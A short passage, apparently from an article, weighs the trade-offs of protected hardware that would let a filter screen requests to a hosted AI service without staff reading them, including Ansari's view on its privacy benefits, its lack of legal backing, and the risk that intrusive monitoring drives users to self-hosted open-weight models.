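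Protected hardware might eventually let a filter check requests without the host's staff being able to read them. Ansari thinks such hardware could preserve privacy in principle, but no legal framework yet exists for requiring it. The hardware would also make investigations harder, because staff could not compare the text of requests from different accounts. If monitoring becomes too intrusive, people with nothing to hide will have a reason to run open-weight models themselves, where no host can detect misuse.
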